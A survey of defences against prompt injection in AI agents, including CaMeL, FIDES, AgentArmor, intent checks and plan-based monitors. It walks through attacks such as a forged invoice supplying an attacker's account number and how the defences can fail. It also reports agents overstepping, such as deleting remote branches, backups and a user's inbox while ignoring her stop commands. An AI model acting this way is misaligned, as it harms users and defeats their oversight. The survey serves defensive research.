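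*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains a flaw that Google DeepMind researchers found in this scheme, using their example. A user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested in a meeting, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The reading model has to extract the address. Someone who can edit the notes can make it return a different one, and the planning model will send the document there even though the planted text never reaches it.

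*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) proposes CaMeL (CApabilities for MachinE Learning). The planning model sees only the user's request and writes a complete program for the task, in a restricted version of Python, before the system reads any untrusted content. A custom interpreter then runs the program one step at a time and gives each tool result labels, called capabilities, that record its source and permitted readers.

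When the program needs a value from free text, it calls the reading model with the text, a question and a required format, such as an email address. The answer goes into a variable, and the interpreter gives that variable the combined label of everything it came from. The interpreter also acts as a reference monitor. Before each tool call, it checks the arguments' labels against the policy for that tool, then runs the call, refuses it or asks the user.

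### The forged invoice as a program

For "Pay the plumber's invoice in Friday's email", the planning model might write this:

```
email   = find_email(sender="plumber", day="Friday")
amount  = reading_model("Find the amount due", email, format=Money)
account = reading_model("Find the account number", email, format=AccountNumber)
pay(to=account, amount=amount)
```

Suppose the policy for `pay` requires a trusted account number but accepts an untrusted amount of up to £500. The first line returns an email that an outsider could have written, so the interpreter labels it untrusted. The amount and the account number inherit that label. The required format would keep out a sentence of instructions, but it accepts any well-formed account number, including the attacker's. The check fails on the last line because `to` is untrusted, even if nothing in the email looks suspicious, and the interpreter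 asks the user before making the payment.

CaMeL also handles planted instructions well. A line in the email telling the agent to forward the user's files or make a second payment to the attacker has no effect, because the program contains neither call and the model that reads the email has no tools.

The plumber's genuine invoice also fails the check on the same line, and a user who approves a forged invoice without comparing it with an earlier bill still pays the thief. Replacing the third line with a lookup in the user's saved payees would be better, because a forger could then change only the amount, up to £500.

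According to Aljumaily and colleagues, CaMeL's developers reported in 2025 that it solved 77% of AgentDojo tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025), a critique from a security company, gives CaMeL's figure as 67%. Either figure is high for a system with such strict rules.

Kolluri and colleagues argue that comparisons of this kind are unfair to the defence. A protected agent's task counts as complete only if nobody had to approve anything, while the unprotected agent acts as if a person had approved every step. Many products ask users before most consequential actions. If CaMeL could do the same, it would complete some of the tasks it now fails, though it would have to interrupt the user.

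### FIDES: labelling the conversation

CaMeL's planning model writes the whole program before the emails are read. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps the ordinary agent loop, in which the model chooses one call at a time. It labels the conversation as a whole, as well as each message, tool argument and result.

When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the conversation has, FIDES puts the data in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. FIDES can do this field by field, so the model may see when an email arrived but not what it contains. The planning model can pass the variable to another tool without seeing its contents, have a separate model read and process it, or open it. Opening it brings the text into the conversation, which becomes untrusted, and the policy then blocks consequential calls.

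FIDES also has an option for tasks whose next step depends on what the agent reads. For example, a user might ask the agent to check three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The reading model may answer only yes or no, and the label records this limit. An attacker can change the answer but can't fit an instruction into one bit, so a policy may let the planning model see the answer. The date and guests then go to the calendar tool in a variable. A stranger can still add an event by asking for a meeting, but this is roughly what the user requested.

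Costa and colleagues tested FIDES, without this yes-or-no feature, on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Their attack succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent, 21 times against FIDES with its policy checks switched off, and never with them on. The checks also stopped every attack on the ordinary agent, but in most settings they reduced its task completion much more than they reduced that of FIDES. The table gives task completion with no attack.

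| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Some of the loss occurred because GPT-4o confused variable names and made needless calls. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks, compared with 41% with GPT-4o. Both models are old now, and current ones would probably lose fewer tasks this way.

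The zero is less impressive than it looks because the trust labels were guaranteed to be correct, which they wouldn't be in a real mailbox. AgentDojo has no labels of its own, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the suite used it.

The policies used to test FIDES checked only whether the planning model had chosen a call in a trusted conversation, not whether the call's arguments were trusted. The payment for the forged invoice could go through under those policies, because the planning model would leave the account number in its variable and the conversation would stay trusted. FIDES can enforce a stricter policy that requires a trusted account number, but the published completion rates don't include any drop in completion that this policy would cause.

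Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced the release of FIDES as a feature of the company's Agent Framework on 20 May 2026.

### AgentArmor: inferring labels from the run

CaMeL and FIDES change how an agent plans. AgentArmor, developed at ByteDance (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *AGENTARMOR*), leaves the agent unchanged and reconstructs the flow of data from the record of its run. Before each tool call, it turns the prompts, reasoning, earlier calls and results into a graph. It uses a language model to infer which earlier pieces of text led the agent to choose the tool and which supplied each argument.

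A registry adds information missing from the record, such as the fact that copying a code repository creates a folder on disk. It also labels known tools and data as low, medium or high. AgentArmor passes these labels along the graph with the same join rule and blocks a call if low-integrity data reaches a place that requires high integrity.

For the forged invoice, the graph should link the payment to the user's request and the account number to the email. If the model links the account number to the user's request instead, the number gets a trusted label and the payment passes. The rules are strict, but a model guesses some of the labels they depend on. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could exploit this, though they also call the system insensitive to adaptive attacks in the same paper. Their experiments used only AgentDojo's stock attacks, which can't show whether the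 system resists adaptive ones.

On those attacks, AgentArmor cut the attack success rate from 41% to 3%, while task completion without attacks fell only from 73% to 72%. In the same comparison, CaMeL stopped every attack but completed just 48% of tasks, far below its developers' figure. AgentArmor ends the whole run when it finds a violation, and with GPT-4o it completed 48% of user tasks under attack. Stopping is a reasonable response to a violation, but it lets someone who can plant text in an agent's mail keep the agent from finishing its work.

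In most of the attacks AgentArmor missed, the user had told the agent to follow instructions in a file. In one task, the agent has to read a landlord's notices and do exactly what they say, and the attacker's command is in the same file. Operators can forbid the agent from taking instructions from files, which catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate tasks.

### What correct labels leave unprotected

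If the labels and the policy are right, CaMeL can guarantee that untrusted text neither adds a tool call nor supplies an argument that the policy reserves for trusted data. This guarantee holds however clever the planted text is, provided the plan is sensible.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* makes this precise by comparing an agent with a reference agent, which runs the same plan under the same monitor but has a model that never obeys untrusted content. The agent is secure if an injection leaks only what the reference agent would also leak. Suppose a user authorises an assistant to send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An attacker who gets the calendar by injection learns nothing he couldn't have learned by requesting a meeting. The agent therefore passes the test for that injection, even if the user would rather he hadn't seen her calendar.

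Permitted calls can still carry false content. If a user asks for a summary of her mail, an instruction in one email can make the reading model return an empty summary, which the agent will then send. Costa and colleagues note that a policy could also require the content to be trusted. But then the agent couldn't send summaries of strangers' emails.

Data can also bias an agent's judgement. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reviews scientific papers. It gives one submission a better review because the text says leading experts consider it the best work in its field. The submission contains no instruction, and the agent makes no unauthorised call. Qu and colleagues say CaMeL protects fully against injected instructions and forbidden data flows, but not at all against biased judgement or dishonest tools.

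CaMeL and FIDES both assume that tools do what their descriptions say, so their labels would not expose a document converter that also steals passwords.

Data can also carry the wrong label. A company might mark its customer database as trusted even though customers type in their own names and addresses. If an agent copied a saved payee from an emailed invoice, that payee is no safer than the email. *MemLineage* (2026) points out that FIDES erases its labels at the end of each run, so text saved to long-term memory can return in a later session with no record of its origin. Records can also be forged, and *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) recommends trusting a value only if it came in response to a lookup that the agent actually made.

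Finally, an agent can reveal a secret through the pattern of its calls. Tallam and Miller give the example of a program that takes a secret number and fetches a web page that many times. No call contains the number, but whoever runs the website can learn it by counting the visits. Costa and colleagues exclude such leaks from their guarantee, because preventing them would mean blocking almost every call that outsiders can see once the agent had read anything secret.

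### Blocked tasks, spreading labels and written rules

Labels interfere most with tasks whose next step depends on untrusted text. Costa and colleagues put about 44% of AgentDojo's banking tasks and 43% of its Slack tasks in this category, but only 5% of its workspace tasks. In many of the banking tasks, the agent has to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is designed to prevent. Labels would interfere much less in an office that mostly forwards and summarises documents than in one that works through instructions arriving by email.

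The restrictions can also lead an agent to decide with less information. In one banking task, the user wanted a new password if any recent transaction looked suspicious. FIDES had hidden the transaction descriptions, which outsiders can write, but left the amounts and dates visible. The model judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password without opening the descriptions. AgentDojo counted this as a success, and the agent broke no policy, but a careful person would have read the descriptions first.

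Labels tend to get stricter as a task gets longer or a system gets larger, because each new document can make the result's label stricter and the join rule never makes it less strict. Eventually most actions need approval. Researchers call this label creep. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) varied the size, layout and tool allocation of simulated agent systems. These choices strongly affected how much useful work the labels blocked, but the labels blocked some useful work in every design.

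The remedy is to allow controlled exceptions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) defines two kinds. Declassification permits a specified release of sensitive data, and endorsement lets selected untrusted data count as trusted for a defined purpose. Kolluri and colleagues built endorsement into Prudentia, a version of FIDES that also gives the planning model the labels and policies. If an email lists ten tasks that each need a consequential call, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving each call.

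Endorsement suits the to-do list because the user can read it and see whether she wants those things done. It is dangerous for the forged invoice because she may glance at the email, see the right plumber and amount, and endorse all of it, which makes the attacker's account number trusted too. For payments, it would be safer to endorse only the amount and take the account number from elsewhere.

Even so, labels can mean fewer interruptions than the usual alternative of asking the user about every consequential action. On AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent needed about 48 approvals across the tasks it completed. Adding labels to the same agent cut this to 32, and FIDES needed 19. Prudentia completed 59% of tasks with no approvals, against 50% for FIDES and 24% for the ordinary agent. These figures are based on the calls that would have needed approval, assuming the user says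 yes, so they measure how often users would be asked but not how well they would decide.

Running a second model also takes time. In Wang and colleagues' measurements, CaMeL took about 47 seconds and AgentArmor about 21. That may be fine for a monthly report but is too slow for live customer chat.

Someone also has to write the policies. CaMeL needs one for each tool, and Tallam and Miller expect large organisations with hundreds of tools to have duplicated and inconsistent rules. They suggest shared rule libraries and looser checks for low-risk actions. Home users have no security team to write policies for them. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he struggles to think through such policies himself. For the plumber's invoice alone, someone must decide whether an amount from an email is acceptable, up to what limit, and who may add a payee.

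## What counts as the user's intent

Rules about payees and spending limits are a proxy for what the user wants. Intent verification is meant to check the user's intent more directly, but it requires some statement of that intent, and "intent" can mean several things.

In the plumber's invoice example, the user's words are "Pay the plumber's invoice in Friday's email." Her goal is for the plumber to get the money she owes him. She probably authorises the agent to search the mailbox, read one message and make a single payment. Someone also deployed the agent for a purpose, perhaps to handle household bills. The user sets that purpose if she runs the agent herself, but at work her employer sets it, and an honest request can fall outside it.

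A system can record the user's words, but a person or a model has to infer the goal and the authorised actions. The goal is a poor guide to what the agent may do, because the agent could reach it in ways the user would never accept, such as taking out a loan in her name to pay a plumber.

### Related to the goal, but not authorised

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes several incidents that the company logged with its agents. One user asked for a clean-up of old branches, which are separate lines of work in a code project. The agent listed the branches on the shared remote server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The request could be read that way, but the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine, and the deletion was irreversible. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with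 the most similar name, which could have been someone else's.

A user who asks "Can we fix this?" may only want to hear what a fix would involve. Anthropic's check treats anything the agent chooses by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

An agent can also exceed the user's intent just by reading data. For an experiment on supervising agents, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) scripted a day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond the day's stated goals. In one kind of overreach, the agent read the user's bank activity to help with a trip budget, which might well have been useful but which nobody had asked it to do.

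Relevance and authorisation are hard to keep apart, even in a formal definition. In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, Siu, He and colleagues (2026) define a function Hₐ that returns 1 if an action contributes to the user's objective and 0 if it doesn't. In one of their examples, a cooking assistant that should suggest recipes turns on the microphone to listen for ingredients. They concede that the recording could turn up relevant ingredients, but score it 0 because a request for recipes doesn't authorise recording. That score depends on permission, which isn't part of the definition, so a check built from the definition alone might allow the recording.

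### Vague requests

In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often coding agents overstep when nobody is attacking them. In one scenario, the user casually asks the agent to tidy up a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and the fifth is an old backup containing the only copy of a live system's passwords. A cautious agent would delete the rubbish and ask about the rest. Three of the four products they tested deleted the backup.

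The benchmark uses *A* for the set of actions that the prompt authorises, explicitly or implicitly. An action is overeager if it lies outside *A* and either changes something or reads from a listed sensitive location, such as a folder of access keys. Applying this definition requires knowing what *A* contains, which a vague prompt doesn't settle. The benchmark therefore fixes *A* in advance for each of its 500 scenarios. A second labelling of 50 samples agreed with the first well but not perfectly (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.73).

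The team also ran scenarios with and without a paragraph stating the scope of the user's consent. Claude Code took an overeager action in 0.0% of runs with the paragraph and 17.1% without it. Users can apparently prevent much of this by stating the limits, but they rarely do. The product mattered more than the model inside it. OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model, compared with 5.4% to 27.7% for the three more permissive products. A verifier has no more information than the agent about what a vague request permits, so asking the user is often the only way to find out.

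### Permission delegated to content

When a user tells an agent to "follow this recipe", a stranger's web page becomes a source of legitimate instructions, such as what temperature to set the oven to. It is hard to say how far that permission extends.

According to *AIRGuard* (2026), content may inform an agent, but only the user's task, a trusted policy or explicit consent can authorise an action with side effects. *MobileGrail* (2026) sets a more specific rule that content may fill in a missing detail but not add an operation. If the user wants the hotel's address in a calendar event, the agent may take it from the booking confirmation. If the confirmation also contains an instruction to forward the itinerary to an outside address, the agent may not follow it, because forwarding is a new operation that the user hasn't authorised. Under the same rule, "do what Ella tells you" doesn't let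 Ella order a transfer to her own account, even though the user's literal words cover it.

This rule works better for a recipe than for an installation guide. A README, the file that explains how to set up a software project, often consists largely of commands, and a user who asks an agent to install the project wants it to run them. *You Told Me to Do It* (2026) found that agents often obeyed hostile instructions anywhere in README files, and also followed links and ran what they found there. A ban on new operations would block both the attack and the installation.

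Knowing who wrote a piece of content only partly helps determine whether it has authority over an agent. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes content supplied for a task from content with authority to govern the task. An operator can require an agent to obey an authenticated permission checker, but a document doesn't gain that authority by claiming to contain an official decision. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* adds that a valid signature shows who signed a record, but not whether its content has authority.

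Siu and colleagues' framework goes wrong at this point. In their example, the user asks the cooking assistant to order ingredients, and the recipe page says to use the payment method ending in 9876. They call this a violation even though the order serves the user's goal, because only she should choose how to pay. But their combined definition of a secure action includes these two conditions:

- the action serves the objective (Hₐ = 1);
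- every instruction behind the action came from an authenticated source, *or* the action serves the objective (Hₐ = 1).

Any action that meets the first condition also meets the second, so the test of sources never blocks anything. The "or" is meant to let agents follow recipes, but it also lets the payment instruction through.

### Requests that change midway

Suppose the user writes, "Hold off on the plumber until I've checked the tap," while the agent is still searching her mail. A verifier that kept only the original request would allow the payment. Siu and colleagues derive the objective from the prompt that started the task, so under their framework her second message would have no effect unless it counted as a new task.

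*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) offers a more workable rule. It defines a side constraint as a user's instruction about how the agent should carry out a task, which applies until the user revises or revokes it or its scope ends. In one example, a user asks the agent to email Sarah that he is running late, and from then on to show him each draft before sending it. The task ends when Sarah gets her email, but the constraint also covers later emails. A verifier therefore needs a list of the constraints in force, and only the user's own messages should be able to change it.

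*Before Acting, Change the State* (2026) describes a safeguard for web agents that takes permissions only from the user's words and requires an exact quotation for each one. This prevents web pages from adding permissions and lets a reviewer see where each one came from. But the quoted words can still be ambiguous, so a model could quote "clean up my branches" to justify deleting the remote ones.

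### The inbox deletion and lost constraints

An instruction can also disappear without anyone changing it. In February 2026, Meta alignment director Summer Yue's OpenClaw agent lost her instruction and deleted her email. Ying and colleagues give the instruction as "Do not delete any emails", but in her own post, which Willison (2026) reproduces, Yue says she asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to".

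Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the same workflow had run on a test inbox for weeks. Yue's real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction (context compression, usually by summary), and she believes the agent lost her instruction at that point.

The published accounts all rest on Yue's posts, and her explanation is incomplete. Her screenshot shows her writing "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW" within about two minutes, while the agent carried on. Compaction could explain why it began deleting, but not why it ignored new orders. One guess is that the software didn't pass her messages to the model while it was working. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying she had already removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find and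 might have missed one. The extent of the damage is also unclear. Goldman reports that the agent deleted the whole inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only that it reportedly tried to delete her emails.

Experiments show that compaction can cause this kind of failure. Wang and colleagues gave a similar task to an agent running gpt-oss-120b, an open-weights model, with a summarising prompt chosen to match the incident. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction. Afterwards, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of these the summary had omitted the constraint. Repeating the constraint in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions to 13. Some may have remained because a summary can also distort the task. In one session, the summary had changed a request for suggestions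 into an order to delete promotional and spam emails.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested seven models on nine tasks and found that compaction raised the rate of rule-breaking from 0% to 30%. On five of the models, agents broke the rule in 38% of cases when the summary dropped it and never when the summary kept it. Compaction had no effect on violations when the rule was in the operator's system message, which the software preserved, but raised them by 50 percentage points when the same rule was in a user's message. Copying the rules back in after each compaction reduced violations to zero.

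The share of constraints lost in summarising varies widely. The methods that Wang and colleagues tested kept only 17% of constraints on average, but these were mostly open-weights models and simple truncation methods. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 real coding sessions, in which summaries kept 81% of 269 user constraints. The summaries dropped 6% of instructions about what to build, but 37% of instructions about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suspect that a model writing a summary keeps the information needed to continue the task, and prohibitions aren't needed for that.

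An agent's long-term memory can turn a mere claim into a permission. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes "authority collapse", in which software that condenses stored memories keeps a claim but drops the limits on its use. This happened in 48 of 49 tested combinations of memory system and model.

A verifier can avoid most of this by keeping the user's messages word for word outside the agent's context. Wang and colleagues instead used a model to extract the constraints and store them separately, which preserved more than 90% of them, up from 17%. The lost constraints could still include an instruction not to delete anything.

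### Four kinds of integrity

Qu and colleagues, a different group from the one behind *Overeager Coding Agents*, argue that the field lacks a definition of a secure agent. Their May 2026 paper proposes that an agent's execution should faithfully reflect its user's intent, and breaks this down into four properties:

- **Instruction integrity:** every action traces back to an instruction from an authenticated user. If she tells the agent to follow some outside content, this covers actions within the scope she delegated.
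- **Data-flow integrity:** data reaches a tool only if the rules about its origin allow it, so a password read during debugging can't end up in an email.
- **Judgement integrity:** hostile text doesn't distort the agent's decisions.
- **Tool integrity:** each tool does what it declares and has no hidden effects.

They define judgement integrity with a formula:

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

Here *q* is the user's request, *d* is the untrusted material the agent must read, *J* is the resulting decision, and δ is added text that wouldn't change the correct answer. In the example of the paper-reviewing agent, δ is the inserted sentence about what leading experts think. That sentence doesn't change the paper's contribution, so the agent should give the same score with or without it.

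A reviewer that scores every paper six out of ten satisfies this formula perfectly, so good judgement must require more than this property. Using the formula also requires someone to identify which additions are irrelevant. That is easy with flattery, but harder with a claim that another laboratory has repeated the experiment, because the claim would matter if it were true.

Qu and colleagues argue that the four properties together are sufficient to prevent every attack. At each step, an agent either reasons about data, constructs a tool call or executes one, and an attacker can succeed only by corrupting one of these operations. Judgement integrity protects the reasoning. When the agent constructs a call, instruction integrity protects the choice of tool and data-flow integrity protects the arguments. Tool integrity protects the execution. The argument assumes that these are the only operations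 and that each is fully protected.

The division into operations is reasonable, but the properties probably don't protect each one fully. With the forged invoice, the agent reads the account number correctly and the number is relevant, so judgement integrity doesn't apply. The payment traces back to the user's instruction, and the payment tool works as declared. Only data-flow integrity could stop the payment, and only if someone has written a rule against taking account numbers from emails. The four properties are therefore sufficient only with the right rules, which someone has to work out from what the user wants.

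The argument also covers only attacks, and nobody attacked Yue's agent. Its deletions arguably traced back to her own request. Qu and colleagues compare an agent to a compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, and cite a proof that one C compiler preserves the meaning of the programs it translates. But such a proof requires a formal definition of what the source code means, and a request like "clean up my branches" has no such definition. They answer the objection that their standard is too strong by calling it an ideal to measure systems against, and it is useful for that.

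None of the eleven defences rated, six for agents in general and five for OpenClaw, fully covered all four properties. Three of the OpenClaw defences (IronClaw, SeClaw and SecureClaw) had some mechanism for each property but gave only partial protection. No defence fully enforced judgement integrity or tool integrity. The ratings are based on how the systems are designed, not on attacks against them.

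### Intent profiles

*Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026) checks an agent's behaviour against the purpose for which an organisation deployed it. The method, developed at Microsoft, uses a model to condense the organisation's policies, a description of the agent's role and the developer's configuration into an intent profile. If these sources conflict, the organisation's policies come first and the developer's configuration last. The profile has five parts: the agent's purpose, the tasks it may do, the tools it may use and how, the data it may use, and what it must refuse or refer to someone else. The profile excludes the user's request because the user may be mistaken or hostile.

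A detector then sorts each request into one of four classes. A benign request fits the profile. An out-of-scope request is made in good faith but doesn't fit, an abusive one is a deliberate attempt to repurpose the agent, and a malicious one is meant as an explicit attack. The same text can belong to different classes for different agents. A security agent may legitimately analyse a prompt injection that a travel agent should ignore.

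To test this, the team generated 1,000 requests, assigning each its correct class before a model wrote the text. After automatic checks, 887 requests for 35 agents remained, and a manual review of 100 found 98 correctly labelled. In a separate test, the team ran monitors on 10,536 completed AgentDojo runs, of which 2,480 contained a successful attack.

| Test | No information about the agent | Raw information | Intent profile |
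|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting requests into four classes (average F1) | 43% | 45% | 79% |
| Recognising out-of-scope requests (F1) | 2% | 8% | 76% |
| Recognising malicious requests (F1) | 41% | 50% | 72% |
| Finding successful attacks in AgentDojo runs (AUROC) | 84.3% | 89.7% | 94.9% |

F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of real cases found. AUROC is the chance that a monitor gives a successful attack a higher score than a run without one, so random guessing scores 50%.

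The increase from 45% to 79% is striking because the profile is drawn from the same documents that the detector received in raw form. Part of the increase may come from the set-up, because MAI-Thinking-1 both extracted the profiles and determined which generated requests were valid. The profiles and the accepted requests may therefore reflect the same interpretation of the policies.

The AgentDojo result avoids this problem because program code determined which attacks had succeeded. The gain is smaller, and may not come from the agent's purpose alone, because those profiles also limited where tool arguments could come from. AlignmentCheck, an existing monitor that compares behaviour with the user's request, had a lower AUROC of 90.9%, but at a fixed threshold 96% of its alarms were correct, against 76% for the profile-based monitor. Only 97 of the runs were free of attacks, so the test provides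 little evidence about false alarms in ordinary work.

Copty and colleagues also used profiles to rewrite or block incoming content before the agent read it. In simulated responses, the agent handled 85% of requests correctly with this method (averaged over the four classes), compared with 78% with an existing filter and 69% with no protection. The method outperformed the filter mainly on out-of-scope requests. Both scored 66% on malicious requests, and the profile-based method cut success on benign requests from 97% to 91%. Profiles therefore look more useful for handling out-of-scope requests than for stopping attackers.

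### When the email supplies the account number

In the hard invoice case, where only the account number is false, the user's request covers a payment, and her agent is meant to pay bills. *MobileGrail*'s rule lets the email fill in missing details, including the account number. The trust rules in *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) treat content the user directed the agent to retrieve as more relevant than content it comes across by chance, and she directed it to this email. The payment defeats her goal because the plumber doesn't get his money, but nothing in the request or the email shows this.

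She authorised a payment and left the choice of recipient to whoever wrote the email. An agent might also have to fill in a missing hotel address, but a mistake there might cost her a taxi fare, while a wrong account number costs her the whole payment. An intent check therefore has to establish who decided the important details as well as whether the user authorised the action. *MobileGrail* requires the system to keep each filled-in value with its source, so a later check could at least find that the number came from an email. If she had asked the agent to pay "the account we used in May", her request would have ruled out the attacker's number, and software could have checked the number in the email against that account.

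## Checking tool calls against a plan or policy

Nobody can write down the right account number for every request in advance, so several systems have a model work out the expected actions from the request before the agent reads anything a stranger could have written. They then compare each proposed call with those expected actions. An attacker who controls an email can influence what the agent proposes, but not the actions it is checked against.

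CaMeL also plans before reading untrusted data, but it executes the plan directly. The systems described here let an ordinary agent choose each tool call and use the plan only to check those choices.

### The general procedure

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* gives a general model of agents with a planner that works only from the user's request and a monitor on every call. When the plan serves as a check on an ordinary agent, the procedure is as follows:

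1. Give a planning model the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools, and nothing else.
2. Have it write a reference, which may be a list of expected calls, a sequence, or rules about which calls are allowed. For each argument, the reference may give a value, a source or nothing.
3. Let the agent work as usual, but hold each call it proposes.
4. Compare the tool's name with the reference.
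5. Compare each argument with the expected value or source.
6. Run the call if everything matches. Otherwise refuse it, refer it to a judge model or ask the user.
7. In some systems, add an approved departure to the reference. Return to step 3.

Ordinary code can make the comparisons in steps 4 and 5, so planted text can't change how they are made. But a model writes the reference, and if the reference is bad, even an exact comparison will let harmful calls through.

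How much of a plan the planner can write in advance depends on the request. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts user tasks by how much they leave to outside content. A request to change an address leaves nothing open if it gives the new address in full. "Pay the bill in bill-december-2023.txt" names the action but leaves the payee and the amount to the file. A request to do everything on an online to-do list doesn't name the actions, so the planner can plan little beyond opening the list.

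### What each system fixes in advance

The strictest reference for checking an agent's tool calls is a set of complete calls. In *PlanGuard* (Gong and Deng, 2026), an isolated planner writes this set, giving a tool name and exact arguments for each call. Code approves any agent call that matches one in the set and blocks any call to a tool that isn't in the set. If the tool is in the set but the arguments differ, a judge model decides whether the difference matters. Many differences don't matter, such as when the planner writes a date as "last_week" and the agent writes "lastweek".

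PlanGuard's judge also reads the reasoning the agent wrote before the call. This is an odd choice, since Gong and Deng criticise another defence because hostile content can corrupt an agent's reasoning as well as its actions.

*DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also fixes the order of the calls. Its planner writes the shortest sequence of tools that would complete the task, with a checklist of the arguments each tool needs and where they should come from. The checklist catches attacks that reuse an expected tool. For example, if the user wants a flight from Paris to London, a planted request for one from London to New York uses the same booking tool but fails the checklist because the cities don't match.

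DRIFT treats an unplanned call according to the harm the tool could do. A model sorts the tools into those that only read data, those that change data and those that interact with outside parties, such as an email tool. DRIFT allows unplanned reads. For other unplanned calls, a judge model uses the request and the planned and actual sequences of calls to assess whether the agent is still working on the user's task. If it is, DRIFT runs the call and adds it to the plan; otherwise, it leaves the decision to the user. Another model searches each tool result for instructions that conflict with the request, and software removes them before the text enters the agent's memory.

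The exemption for reads is convenient but not entirely safe. Fetching a web page looks like a read, but the URL the agent requests can carry stolen data to whoever runs the site.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks tool calls against rules instead of a list of calls. Each rule allows or forbids one tool when its arguments meet certain conditions. For example, a rule might allow Slack messages only to a particular person. Rules that forbid a call take priority, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. A model writes the first set of rules from the user's request.

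Progent can revise the rules during the task. After each call, a model that hasn't seen the result decides whether it might bear on the rules. If it might, the model reads the result and proposes a new policy. A solver, which is a program that settles logical formulas, then compares the new policy P′ with the current policy P. Writing A(P) for the set of calls that P allows, the solver checks whether

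A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Progent adopts a new policy automatically if it allows nothing that the old one didn't. If the new policy would allow even one extra call, Progent needs approval first, which can come from a person, a standing rule for that tool, or a setting that accepts or rejects all such requests. Between approvals, the agent's permissions cannot grow, even if an attacker completely fools the model that writes the rules.

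For example, a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The email asks the agent to summarize recent messages and post the summary to the user's Slack. The model therefore proposes adding the tools for this, which requires approval. Once the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the model limits posting to that name, a change that doesn't require approval. If one of the recent messages tells the agent to forward the inbox to a stranger, Progent can't allow it without further approval, because no rule covers sending email.

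Liang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SIEVE*, represent the plan as a graph of expected calls and the order in which they may occur. The graph also ties each argument to one of three things:

- a value in the user's request, such as a payment of $50;
- a named field in an earlier result, such as the temperature from a weather tool;
- an earlier result as a whole, if the planner can't tell where in it the value will appear.

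Code approves a call only if it matches exactly one step that is due and every argument has the expected value. It can't settle an argument that could be anywhere in an email. SIEVE gives such calls, and any that depart from the graph, a score:

S = 0.1 × relevance + 0.7 × necessity + 0.1 × source + 0.1 × (1 − risk)

Relevance measures how closely the agent's justification resembles the request. A judge model rates necessity, or how much the user's task needs the call. The source and risk terms use preset scores for the origin of the information and for the tool, respectively. SIEVE runs the call if S is at least 0.8, blocks it if S is 0.5 or less, and prompts the user if S falls between those values. When a departure is approved, SIEVE adds it to the graph.

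The risk term has little effect. Sending money has the highest possible risk, 1.0, but this lowers the score by only 0.1, so a payment can still score as high as 0.9 and go through without the system consulting the user.

### The systems' own results

The four papers use different test suites. InjecAgent contains 1,054 attacks on agents with tools, Agent Security Bench (ASB) covers ten kinds of agent, and AgentLure contains attacks disguised as part of the user's task. Each pair of figures in the table shows the rate without the defence, then with it. Task completion was measured in runs with no attack.

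| System | Test suite | Agent's model | Attack success | Task completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanGuard | InjecAgent | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 72.8% → 0% | not measured |
| DRIFT | AgentDojo | GPT-4o-mini | 30.7% → 1.4% | 63.6% → 57.3% |
| DRIFT | AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 51.7% → 1.7% | 70.9% → 71.6% |
| Progent | AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 39.9% → 1.0% | about the same |
| Progent | ASB | GPT-4o | 70.3% → 3.9% | about the same |
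| SIEVE | AgentDojo, strongest attack | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 41.3% → 0.8% | 89.7% → 87.6% |
| SIEVE | AgentLure | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.1% → 5.9% | 100% → 97.5% |

These figures can't be used to rank the systems, because the experimental set-ups must have differed. Even on the same suite with the same model, attacks on the undefended agent succeeded 52% of the time in the DRIFT experiments and 40% of the time in the Progent experiments.

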